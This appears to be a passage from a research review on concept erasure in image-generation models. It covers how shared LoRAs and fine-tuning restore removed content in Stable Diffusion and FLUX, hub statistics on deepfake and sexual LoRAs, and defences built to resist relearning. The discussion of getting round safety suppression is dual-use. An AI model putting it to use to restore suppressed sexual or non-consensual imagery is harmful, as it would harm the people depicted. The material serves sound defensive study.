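Relearning normally requires pictures, captions, a suitable graphics card and some knowledge of how to train a model. With a shared LoRA, only the person who makes it needs any of these. A LoRA the size of Li and colleagues' takes up about 1.6 MB when stored at two bytes per number, compared with 1.7 GB for the U-Net it modifies. Merging requires larger downloads, but the merge is simple arithmetic that an ordinary processor can do.

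Sharing reduces the protection that slow relearning offers. If a thousand people each ran Liu and Zhang's four-minute DreamBooth training, they would use about 67 hours of computing time in total. If one person ran it and shared the result, the total would be four minutes. An erasure that took a hundred times as much training to undo would deter many individuals, but one person could still undo it in about seven hours, and everyone else could use the shared result without any training.

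A shared LoRA saves other people work only if it is compatible with their checkpoints. A LoRA that restores golf balls to one erased checkpoint should work on copies of it and on models that users have lightly fine-tuned from it. It might not work on a checkpoint from which the developer erased golf balls in a different way, because the LoRA partly learned to undo the first edit. Nobody seems to have tested this. Li and colleagues' Van Gogh LoRAs would suit a first test, because they trained one for each of six erasure methods applied to the same original model, and a researcher could try each LoRA on the other five checkpoints.

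## What users did after filtered Stable Diffusion and FLUX releases

Experiments show that users can restore an erased concept, but not how many do. The best evidence on that comes from open models that developers have released since 2022 with some content removed, mostly sexual content. Users who want the missing content can restore it by fine-tuning, stay with an older model that still has it, or move to a rival model. Only fine-tuning undoes the developer's work, because the other two choices leave the new model unchanged but with fewer users.

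The developers removed content at different stages. Filtering content out of the data before training is meant to keep the model from learning it. Suppressing content after training is concept erasure, even when developers don't call it that.

| Release | Date | Filtered before training | Suppressed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | November 2022 | Yes, strictly | None described |
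| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | Yes, more loosely | None described |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | Yes | Unclear |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed at launch |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | June 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | Yes | Yes |

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI, the company that publishes Stable Diffusion, took the training pictures for version 2.0 from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. It then filtered them for adult content, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* explains. The filter relies on a classifier that scores each picture from 0 (almost certainly harmless) to 1 (almost certainly explicit), and it keeps a picture $x$ only if

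$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) < 0.1$$

This filter drops a holiday photo that scores 0.3, even though the photo is probably harmless. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the threshold as conservative. The developers trained the base version from scratch on the remaining pictures for 1.4 million steps. The card lists 200,000 GPU-hours for training.

Artnet News overstated the filter's effect when it reported that the filter had removed the ability to create explicit images. On the benchmark that Gandikota and colleagues used, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found on the same benchmark that filtering alone reduced such images less than steering the unfiltered version 1.4 away from unwanted content during image generation. Doing both worked best, but anyone who has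 the weights can leave the steering off.

Version 2.0 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION trained on its own public data. Users soon noticed that naming Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, no longer gave pictures in his style, and that celebrities were harder to generate. Some suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied it. According to Fortune (2022), he attributed the loss of sexual content to the cleaned-up data and the other losses to the new encoder. He said OpenAI's data had contained many artists and celebrities, while LAION's didn't.

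If Mostaque was right, the illustrator's pictures were still in the training data, and mainly his name had stopped working in prompts. This would resemble erasing a concept by redirecting its name, even though nobody had edited the model. Textual inversion could test whether the model had learned his style.

### Complaints and the first attempts to restore content

Some users got better pictures from version 2.0 without any training. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) noted that old tricks such as adding the illustrator's name had stopped working, but negative prompts worked extremely well. Negative prompts can improve a picture but can't supply a style the model has never learned.

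Other users accused Stability AI of censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes one community group that wanted to break away from Stable Diffusion and planned to raise money for models without restrictions. ("NSFW", short for "not safe for work", usually means sexual content.) Mostaque replied that an open model shouldn't be able to draw both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed.

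He also expected users to restore what they missed. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people can top as they like through DreamBooth, and said that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. Stability AI therefore didn't regard fine-tuning as a way around its filter. The company used the filter to control what the unmodified model would draw, and let users decide what to add.

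### The looser filter of version 2.1

The first large restoration came from Stability AI itself. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledges that its filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. About two weeks after releasing version 2.0, it released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned from 2.0 on data chosen with a looser filter.

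Microsoft's model catalogue lists 55,000 further training steps at the old threshold of 0.1, then 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98. The looser filter keeps holiday photos, but also pictures that the classifier rates at 0.95. Stability AI writes that the new filter still removed adult content, but it probably removed only the most obvious pictures.

Those 155,000 steps are about 9% of the 1.69 million that went into the high-resolution version of 2.0. If Stability AI kept the same batch size of 2,048, the model processed about 317 million pictures in this phase, counting repeats. The LoRA that brought Van Gogh's style back in Li and colleagues' test needed about a hundred pictures. This isn't a fair comparison of filtered and erased models, because Stability AI was trying to improve people, anatomy and art styles at once and had no reason to stop as early as possible. But it shows that a company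 can need a lot of training to repair a broad gap in its data, even if a user can fill one small part of that gap with little training.

### Users who stayed with version 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out a month before 2.0, with the old text encoder and without the strict filter. In the Hugging Face discussion *NSFW Filtering*, an anonymous user, R2P2, urged others not to move to version 2 and reported running 1.5 and 2.1 in separate installations. Download counts suggest that many others also kept using 1.5.

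Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face around January 2025 were version 1.5 and SDXL. Together they had about 5 million downloads a month, more than 3 million of them for version 1.5. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 were not in the top two, although both were newer than 1.5.

People were still making LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in summer 2025. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a paper on the security of shared LoRAs, counts 261 new ones on the hub LibLib within a month that summer. It also quotes a vendor's case study in which Civitai, another hub, trains 868,069 LoRAs a month.

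The filter is only one of several possible reasons users stayed with version 1.5. That version runs on modest graphics cards, and LoRAs made for its cross-attention don't fit version 2.0, so users would have had to replace theirs to upgrade. Download counts also include automated downloads and downloads by researchers, many of whom test erasure on these early versions. It is well documented that users stayed with older models, but nobody seems to have measured how much of this was a response to missing content.

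Staying on an older model also takes less effort than restoring a concept to a new one. The user needs only a copy of a file that is already public, and doesn't have to collect pictures, write captions or train anything. A developer who filters a new version or erases concepts from it can't withdraw the old version from people who have it.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and the move to FLUX.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, after again filtering sexual content out of the training data. Users soon posted pictures of people with tangled or missing limbs, and many of them blamed the filter. That suspicion was reasonable after version 2.0, but outsiders couldn't test it because Stability AI never published an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Civitai also temporarily blocked models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because of doubts about its licence,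 which gave people who share LoRAs another reason to use other models.

Black Forest Labs launched FLUX.1 on 1 August 2024 (Black Forest Labs, 2024). The company's founders had created the original Stable Diffusion at university, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Made by Stable Diffusion Inventors on Par With Midjourney* (2024). ETCentric's *Black Forest Labs Announces Suite of Text-to-Image Models* cites tests by the news site Decrypt in which FLUX.1 outperformed Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

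Around January 2025, FLUX.1 dev had more than a million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. But people who moved to it got better pictures as well as a different data policy, so their move is weak evidence of how users respond to filtering. A better test would compare models of about the same quality that differ mainly in what their developers removed.

It isn't even clear that FLUX.1 had less removed from it. PetaPixel reported at the launch that Black Forest Labs hadn't disclosed its training data. In its *Training Data Disclosure*, an undated statement about the whole FLUX family, the company says it takes steps to filter out harmful and illegal content, but the part about filtering doesn't distinguish FLUX.1 from later models. The earlier finding that artists' signatures became more common after LoRA training on unsigned cartoons hints that something in FLUX.1 had been suppressed, but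 nothing published settles whether a missing concept was filtered out of the training data or suppressed later.

### FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs gives much more detail about its later models. One of these, FLUX.1 Kontext dev, edits pictures from written instructions. According to its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.1 Kontext dev*, the company filtered several categories of sexual content out of the data before training. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to inhibit certain concepts, aiming to prevent illegal sexual images and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

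Outside testers then used text prompts and uploaded pictures to try to get such images from 21 checkpoints of Kontext dev and its hosted counterpart. Black Forest Labs reports "very high resilience" in the final versions but gives no failure rate, and the model card doesn't cover whether the suppression survives fine-tuning.

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 in November 2025. *FLUX.2-dev* (Black Forest Labs, 2025), the model card for the 32-billion-parameter open version, describes the same two stages and a final outside test of about 2,800 prompts. The licence requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand, and the company may check known deployers at random. Someone using the model privately is unlikely to face such a check.

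Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests of five FLUX.2 models on nearly 4,000 prompts. Testers found less than a tenth as many failures as in other popular open models. Fine-tuning after training had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints.

These reductions came on top of the data filter, since the early checkpoints had presumably been trained on filtered data too. Filtering had therefore left a good deal for the later fine-tuning to suppress, perhaps partly because a model can combine harmless features it has learned into a picture of something that was never in its data. If a user's training undid all of the suppression, the failure rate would rise to between 4 and 50 times the released model's. The company gives no comparable figure for what the filter prevented.

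Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its tests "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or LoRAs. It still expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, because they should require more expertise, data and compute. The data filter gives some reason to expect this, since users have to teach the model more, but the suppression gives less, since short training runs have reversed erasure by ESD and other methods on Stable Diffusion. Nobody seems to have published a test on FLUX.2 that would show whether its safeguards are harder to get around.

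Outsiders can't easily check the filtering either. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2. The same outside firm, Cinder, tested FLUX 3 Image Klein, a later open model. According to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes*, that model also had substantially fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open models.

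Users can also restore some content in Kontext and FLUX.2 without training. Both models accept reference pictures, so someone who wanted a golf ball from a model that had lost the concept could upload a photo of one. According to its model card, FLUX.2 needs no fine-tuning for characters, objects or styles. The testers presumably used uploaded pictures as well as prompts because either could bring back removed content. Because users can upload pictures instead of training, the number of LoRAs for these models could understate how often users bring in something the model doesn't know.

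By June 2026, Hugging Face listed 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions and one merge for FLUX.2 dev, which had been downloaded 320,657 times in the preceding month. In January 2025, five months after FLUX.1 came out, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 1,000 FLUX models tagged as LoRAs on the same hub. There are simpler explanations for this gap than effective safeguards, although the safeguards could be working.

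FLUX.2 dev is nearly three times the size of FLUX.1 dev, so it is harder to train on home hardware. Reference pictures also reduce the need for LoRAs. The older count also covers every FLUX model on the hub, while the newer one covers a single checkpoint.

### Counts of add-ons on the hubs

Hawkins and colleagues provide the most detailed count of what people build on these models, focusing on deepfakes, which are realistic generated images of identifiable people. They used Civitai's API to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRAs. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

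That list doesn't separate the models by what they were built on, so the team drew a second sample. They searched Hugging Face and Civitai for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those with few downloads, and kept only LoRAs on Civitai. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from names and descriptions, and generated no images. The Civitai part of the sample looks like this:

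| Civitai LoRAs | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Depicting identifiable people | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Sexual content in the title | 233 (3.3%) | 164 (5.3%) |
| Downloads, all | 8,976,676 | 3,437,262 |
| Downloads, identifiable people | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Downloads, sexual content in the title | 305,355 | 424,176 |

The share of LoRAs depicting real people is three times as high for FLUX as for Stable Diffusion, but the search by name may explain part of the difference. When FLUX was new, uploaders had good reason to put "Flux" in the title so that people wouldn't load the file onto the wrong model. Uploaders of Stable Diffusion LoRAs in 2023 had less reason to name the base model. The two rows for identifiable people total 1,884 LoRAs, only about 5% of the number tagged "Celebrity", so the sample may not represent the rest. The sample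 also combines all versions of Stable Diffusion, so it can't be used to compare the strictly filtered 2.0 with 1.5.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines bounties on Civitai, where users offer a reward for something they want made. Most bounties ask for a LoRA. The buyers want a tool they can reuse and share, which fits the pattern of one person training a LoRA and many downloading it.

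### How many add-ons restore something

A LoRA restores content only if the developer removed that content from the base model, and many of the LoRAs in these counts don't meet that condition. Hawkins and colleagues found models of people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, whom a general image generator had probably never learned to draw by name, so a LoRA for such a person adds something new. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a LoRA for a famous person usually improves a likeness that the model could already draw roughly.

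*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* describes LoRAs as a way to bypass or reshape a model's guardrails. Some LoRAs surely do this, but a request for one doesn't show that the base model had any guardrail to bypass.

Downloads per LoRA are slightly better evidence. The table's figures work out to an average of about 1,120 downloads per FLUX LoRA, and about 2,590 for those with sexual content in their titles, or 2.3 times as many. For Stable Diffusion, the two averages were nearly equal, at about 1,260 and 1,310. Demand for sexual LoRAs was therefore unusually strong on FLUX, which would be expected if the base model lacked this content and users wanted it back.

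There are other explanations, though. FLUX was five months old, so downloads were spread across fewer LoRAs. Stable Diffusion users could also choose complete fine-tuned checkpoints, which the Civitai sample leaves out. Black Forest Labs hadn't disclosed what it removed from FLUX.1, so even a LoRA that filled a gap might have been adding something the model had never learned.

LoRAs of real people are numerous because there are many people to depict, but they show no such demand. They averaged about 670 downloads each on FLUX and 950 on Stable Diffusion, fewer than the average LoRA in either family.

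To measure how much removed content users restored, a researcher would need to know what each developer removed, then count add-ons for that content on the filtered model and on a similar unfiltered one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 come closest to such a pair, but users' move away from 2.0 would distort the result, because a model with few users attracts few add-ons, however much content was removed from it.

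### Changes in hub rules

At the end of 2024, the two large hubs had different rules on real people. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the explicit consent of the people it represented, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited showing real people in sexual or suggestive contexts, but its rule covered the pictures on the site, so an uploader could post a model of a real person as long as the sample images were acceptable.

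Payment companies pushed Civitai to restrict what it hosted in 2025. The site tightened its content rules in April. In May, it lost its card processor over sexual content and stopped hosting models of real people. The United States also passed the Take It Down Act that month. The act requires platforms to have a process, by May 2026, for removing non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers images rather than the models that produce them, so it puts only indirect pressure on sites that host LoRAs.

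There is little evidence on whether removing models works. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links shared in one online community and found 4,216 models that were still accessible. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and nearly all of those were available through a single archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models shared through the archive, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0% had been deleted from the original hub at least once but could still be downloaded.

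The 63.0% shows that deletion often comes too late, but it isn't the share of deletions that fail. The study could count only models whose links still worked, so a model that a hub deleted before anyone copied it wouldn't appear. Uploaders may also have deleted some of the models themselves. Even if a copy survives, a deleted model could have far fewer users because people no longer come across it while browsing the hub. Measuring that would take download counts from before and after the deletion.

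*From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hubs focus on stopping harmful models before publication. Hawkins and colleagues offer some support for this. Civitai strictly banned photorealistic depictions of minors and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for abuse material, and the team found no models that broke this ban in their study.

They also suggest banning the most active uploaders, since 2,804 accounts posted all of the "Celebrity" models and one account posted 975. But those 975 were less than 3% of the total, and about half of the accounts posted only one model, so a hub would have to ban many accounts to remove most of the supply.

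## Erasure methods built to survive fine-tuning

Hubs can only act on models that users upload, so the developer has to build an erasure into the weights if it is to last on a user's own computer. Several research teams have tried to do this since 2023. What a defence has to prevent depends on who does the later training. If the erased concept is golf balls, a well-meaning user fine-tunes on other subjects, and the defence only has to prevent resurgence. A determined user trains on a few dozen pictures of golf balls, and a better-equipped user has thousands and can train every weight for days. Both are trying to make the model relearn the concept, which is much harder to stop.

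### Rehearsing the user's training

One approach is to rehearse the later training before releasing the model. *IMMA* (2023), by Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh, describes this as learning a poor starting point for fine-tuning. The developer's program copies the weights, trains the copy on the unwanted concept as a user would, and measures how well the copy has learned it. It then adjusts the real weights so that the next copy will learn less, and repeats the cycle. In symbols:

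$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta'; D) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \theta - \tau\,\nabla L(\theta; D)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, $D$ for pictures of the concept, $L$ for the usual noise-prediction loss and $\tau$ for the user's learning rate. The formula on the right, the lower level, simulates one step of the user's training, though a program can simulate several. In the formula on the left, the upper level, the developer tries to make that training fail.

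Suppose two erased models draw no golf balls and both have a loss of 1.0 on golf ball pictures. After ten steps of simulated fine-tuning, the loss is 0.3 for one model and 0.9 for the other. An ordinary erasure method would rate the two equally, but this objective favours the model with the loss of 0.9.

The main weakness is that users may train for longer than the rehearsal or in a different way. According to *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), IMMA needs one rehearsal to protect against DreamBooth and another for LoRA training.

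### Making relearning damage other concepts

Meta-Unlearning uses the same kind of rehearsal and adds a penalty for the user. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, argue that erased concepts return partly because the model keeps related harmless ones, which make relearning easier. (This is Hongcheng Gao, not the Gao of *An Illusion of Unlearning?*.) They therefore train the model so that relearning the erased concept destroys some of the related ones. Alongside an ordinary erasure loss, such as ESD's, they minimise

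$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta'; D) - \zeta\,\big[L(\theta'; D_{\text{other}}) - L(\theta; D_{\text{other}})\big]$$

The first term comes from IMMA. The term in brackets measures how much the rehearsed training damages pictures the model should still be able to draw, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the developer encourages that damage.

For a single small step, the formula becomes

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L(\theta; D) + \tau\,\|g\|^2 + \tau\zeta\; g^\top g_{\text{other}}$$

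where $g$ and $g_{\text{other}}$ are the gradients on the erased concept and on everything else. Minimising $\|g\|^2$ flattens the loss around the released weights, so relearning starts slowly. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions. If $g^\top g_{\text{other}}$ is −0.5 and the user's learning rate is 0.1, one step of training on golf balls raises the loss on other pictures by about 0.05.

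The opposition is mutual because $g^\top g_{\text{other}}$ is the same in either order, so a step of training on golf clubs should push the model further away from golf balls. Gao and colleagues designed the method against people who train on the erased concept, but it should also reduce resurgence for this reason.

The flattened loss may give less protection than the formula suggests. The rehearsal uses plain gradient descent, but most users train with Adam, which rescales gradients so that one a tenth as large still produces a step of nearly the same length. Adam should affect the opposing gradients less, but DreamBooth's prior-preservation term might weaken their effect because it trains the model on ordinary pictures from the same category, which repairs some of the damage during fine-tuning.

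Gao and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. On SDXL they erased SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of two artists, then fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on pictures of the erased concept. They report that their method hinders relearning, but the test was short compared with Liu and Zhang's four-minute DreamBooth run, which had 500 steps.

Aladawi and colleagues object that the self-destruction damages the model during legitimate fine-tuning as well as malicious fine-tuning. If golf balls were the erased concept, a golf club that fine-tuned the model on pictures for a brochure, some of them showing balls, might find that it had become worse at drawing everything else on the course.

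### Removing what the layers still compute

Abdalla and colleagues keep the two levels but drop the rehearsal. In GIFT, the lower level trains the whole U-Net on safe pictures in the ordinary way, to preserve its general ability. The upper level changes only the cross-attention layers and minimises

$$L_{\text{upper}} = -L(\theta; D) + \beta \sum_j \|z_j - n_j\|^2$$

where $z_j$ is the output of layer $j$ when the U-Net processes a picture of the concept, and $n_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. The first term makes the model's final predictions for the concept worse. The second makes each layer's output resemble noise, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

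The second term is there because a model's middle layers can still hold the right information when its final prediction is wrong. The last layer can easily discard information about the input, but it can't restore what earlier layers have lost. If only the final prediction is wrong, a user may need to retrain just the last few layers to bring the golf ball back. If the middle layers produce noise too, retraining should have less to recover.

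Abdalla and colleagues argue that the two-level structure also coordinates the goals, because each upper-level step accounts for the preceding lower-level one. This coordination probably has little effect. Their algorithm alternates training steps on the two losses, and the coordinating term in their derivation is very small because it is multiplied by both learning rates.

The test on artists' styles used 40 generated pictures for each of ten artists, 20 to protect Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 to train the protected model. It compared GIFT with IMMA and with a model from which ESD had erased the style. The ESD model could generate a cat in Van Gogh's style by training step 100. The GIFT model produced noise until about step 600, then near-copies of the training pictures instead of the requested cat. The IMMA model produced noise throughout.

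At the speed of Liu and Zhang's graphics card, 600 steps take about five minutes, so the delay is short. More importantly, the GIFT model still hadn't learned to apply the style to new subjects by the end of the run. A user with real paintings might do better, because this test took the pictures for protection and relearning from the same generated set, so the developer had in effect already prepared for the attacker's material.

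The object test is weaker evidence about erasure. It measured whether DreamBooth could teach the model 26 specific items, including a toy tortoise. Stable Diffusion had presumably never learned that particular toy, so the test shows whether GIFT obstructs new learning rather than the recovery of erased concepts.

GIFT does less harm to other training than IMMA does. After protecting models against the tortoise, Abdalla and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach them a particular bass guitar. The GIFT model's results were close to those of an unprotected model, but the IMMA model's were much worse. Zheng and Yeh present IMMA partly as protection for erased models, but in Abdalla and colleagues' sample images for explicit content, a model with both ESD and IMMA neither resisted relearning nor learned harmless subjects well. The team that made these comparisons also developed GIFT, so an independent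 test would be more convincing.

GIFT protects against only one concept at a time, and it needs a representative set of pictures of that concept, which would be hard to assemble for something as broad as violence.

### Protecting against training on other subjects

The remaining defences mainly concern the well-meaning user. Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), from Aladawi and colleagues, adds a short hardening stage to a model that another method has already erased. The developer picks some retained concepts that look like the erased one, runs them through the U-Net and records the inputs to each layer. For each layer, the program finds the main directions in those inputs, enough to cover a chosen share $\gamma$ of their variation. It then continues the erasure training for 100 steps but removes from every update the part that lies along those directions:

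$$\nabla L \;\leftarrow\; \nabla L - \nabla L\,P$$

where $P$ projects onto the recorded directions. The hardening therefore doesn't change how a layer responds to inputs along them.

The projection applies only to the developer's own updates, so it doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does. The released file is an ordinary checkpoint, and nothing in it restricts how a user's training program changes the weights.

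The method could still help, for the same reason that UCE's preservation term might. The hardening doesn't affect inputs along the recorded directions, so plain gradient descent on subjects with such inputs can't cancel it, though it can still cancel the original erasure. But the hardening can only affect golf balls by changing the model's response to them, so a user who trains on golf balls can push the weights back.

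The table shows the results after the team applied PGU and Meta-Unlearning to ESD-u models and fine-tuned them on ten other concepts in turn, using 50 pictures per concept. The revival point is again the number of concepts the model is fine-tuned on before the erased one counts as returned. The peak is the highest share of pictures in which the classifier found the erased concept.

| Defence added to ESD-u | Golf ball: revival point | Golf ball: peak (%) | Van Gogh: revival point | Van Gogh: peak (%) |
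|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75.0 | 6 | 71.4 |
| PGU | 4 | 40.0 | none | 28.6 |
| Meta-Unlearning | none | 22.5 | 7 | 35.2 |

Both defences reduced resurgence considerably. Meta-Unlearning kept golf balls below the 30% threshold, as the argument about opposing gradients would predict, but Van Gogh's style exceeded it by about five points. PGU kept Van Gogh's style below the threshold by a similarly small margin. At the peak, the classifier still found the style in more than a quarter of PGU's pictures, so it is hard to call the protection complete. The team also chose $\gamma$ by trying four values on this same test, and Van Gogh's style returned at two of them.

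Aladawi and colleagues conclude that PGU suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects, which fits their view that networks store objects more compactly than styles. But they tested only one style and one object, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. PGU takes about 6 minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 2 hours and more than 40 GB for Meta-Unlearning.

When the retained concepts were ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, golf balls returned after four concepts. When they were tennis balls, footballs and basketballs, golf balls returned after two. This is surprising if the hardening protects mainly against training on similar inputs, because the sports balls are closer to the subjects of the later training and should have worked better. Aladawi and colleagues argue that smooth white spheres share more visual features with a golf ball, so their directions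 cover more of what the model needs to draw one. But that explanation assumes that the projection limits the user's updates. Either another mechanism is responsible, or the difference between two and four is partly chance.

A developer could get the same revival points without PGU by erasing with ESD-x, which was about four times as robust as ESD-u on golf balls. Adding PGU to the ESD-x golf ball model didn't delay the concept's return at any setting. PGU also didn't help the UCE model whose golf ball erasure had failed, and recognition there reached 95% with or without it.

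### Giving the model something else to draw

DiMUM, from Yuan and colleagues, replaces the concept instead of suppressing it. It pairs the erased concept's prompts with pictures of something else and trains on those pairs with the ordinary loss, so that "a dog in Van Gogh style" comes to mean a dog in an abstract style. It trains on the retained pictures with their true captions at the same time:

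$$L_{\text{DiMUM}} = L(\theta; \text{retained pictures}) + \beta\, L(\theta; \text{old prompts with substitute pictures})$$

The reasoning is that many erasure methods use one loss to push the weights away from the original model and another to hold them near it. Training stops at a point where the loss on ordinary pictures is higher than it could be, so later training on ordinary pictures lowers that loss by moving the weights back toward the original model. DiMUM's two losses are both ordinary losses that can reach a minimum, and once they do, training on other subjects has little to correct.

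Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to draw 50 art styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then trained the model on pictures in the other styles for up to 10,000 steps. The table gives the highest share, at any point in that training, of images for which a classifier's top three guesses included Van Gogh.

| Method | After 1,000 erasure steps (%) | After 2,000 (%) | After 5,000 (%) |
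|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| Scissorhands | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| DiMUM | 17 | 2 | 1 |

DiMUM does best in every column, but SalUn and Scissorhands improve a lot just from running longer. Part of the remedy may be to run erasure for more than the usual few hundred steps. But the starting model learned all 50 styles in only 20,000 steps. Yuan and colleagues consider 1,000 or 2,000 erasure steps reasonable, because a much longer run would lose its advantage over retraining.

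These results also support the idea that fine-tuning brings concepts back by repairing damage. Yuan and colleagues measured overall damage with FID, where higher scores are worse. After 1,000 steps, the three methods where Van Gogh's style returned completely scored between 52 and 71, and the other three scored between 43 and 49. The same three methods had the highest scores after 5,000 steps. This support is indirect because FID covers all the retained pictures, while the repair explanation needs a test of the styles closest to Van Gogh's.

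In a second experiment, on a small model that draws ten kinds of object, DiMUM took longer to work. After 20,000 erasure steps, further training on the other nine kinds brought cats back in as many as 25% of images. After 40,000 steps, the figure was below 6%.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test DiMUM against training on the erased concept, and there is little reason to expect the erasure to survive it. DiMUM uses the ordinary training loss to teach the model a new meaning for some prompts, and a user can teach the old meaning back the same way. DreamBooth ties the concept to a new word, and the substitute meaning might not interfere because DiMUM never trained on that word.

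### Keeping the eraser out of the training

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim et al.) recommends a simpler method, which is to detach a LoRA eraser during fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards. If the eraser stays attached, the model can learn to cancel its effect. Detaching it means that training no longer rewards this cancellation, though the two weight changes might still interfere by accident.

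This method works only if the user cooperates, because anyone who has the weights can leave the eraser off. It is better suited to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers and can reattach the eraser itself.

### Resistance to prompts and resistance to training

Li and colleagues built CeFlune to withstand people who search for unusual inputs, not people who train the model further. It shows that robustness against one kind of attack doesn't imply robustness against another. The method compares each linear layer's responses throughout two generation runs, one prompted with the concept's name and the other with an empty prompt. If a layer's two response curves aren't significantly correlated, the method treats that layer as belonging to the concept. For parachutes, it selects six layers with about 1% of the model's parameters. CeFlune then trains only the selected layers for 600 steps,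 moving predictions away from the concept while keeping the layers' responses near their empty-prompt level.

The choice of layers seems to matter. Across six concepts, CeFlune kept the target out of 96.83% of images, compared with 67.11% when Li and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen layers. Five kinds of input search brought the erased concept back in 23.69% of cases on average, the lowest rate among nine erasure methods. But in the Van Gogh LoRA test, the style returned completely within 100 training steps.

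UCE shows the opposite pattern. Textual inversion recovers most concepts from UCE models, while ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects rarely does. Textual inversion searches for an input that produces the concept and leaves the weights unchanged, so a defence can work by making such inputs hard to find. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can create new ways to produce the concept. A developer who advertises an erased model as "robust" therefore needs to specify whether it resists input searches, fine-tuning or both.

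### What each defence has faced

| Defence | Later training | What remained of the erasure | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style, at least 1,300 steps | All of it, but the model learned other subjects badly too | The GIFT team |
| GIFT | The same | All of it to about step 600, then near-copies of the training pictures | Its own team |
| CeFlune | About 100 pictures in Van Gogh's style, 100 steps | None | Its own team |
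| Meta-Unlearning | Ten other concepts, 500 pictures | Golf ball stayed out; Van Gogh returned in up to 35% of images | The PGU team |
| PGU | The same | Golf ball returned in up to 40%; Van Gogh in up to 29% | Its own team |
| DiMUM | Other styles, up to 10,000 steps | Van Gogh returned in 1% to 17% | Its own team |

The first three rows cover a user deliberately trying to restore an erased concept with a few pictures, and the last three cover a well-meaning user. PGU and DiMUM have results only for the well-meaning user. The nearest thing to an independent test that breaks a defence is the return of Van Gogh's style after Meta-Unlearning, which was a partial failure under training the method wasn't mainly designed to resist.

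None of these tests involves full training on thousands of pictures of the erased concept. Any defence in the weights would probably fail in that case, since even Ren and colleagues' art-free model could learn a painter's style from a few dozen paintings. To do better, a defence has to make the model worse at learning the concept than a model that never knew it. IMMA appears to do this, but it also makes the model worse at learning in general.

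### The cost to neighbouring concepts

Every method here has to separate the erased concept from others that look like it, and that may not be fully possible. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, record the activity of one cross-attention layer for many prompts. The prompts that produce a horse occupy a region $R_{\text{horse}}$ in the space of possible activity. They measure the overlap with other concepts as

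$$\kappa = \frac{\text{volume of } R_{\text{horse}} \text{ shared with other concepts}}{\text{volume of } R_{\text{horse}}}$$

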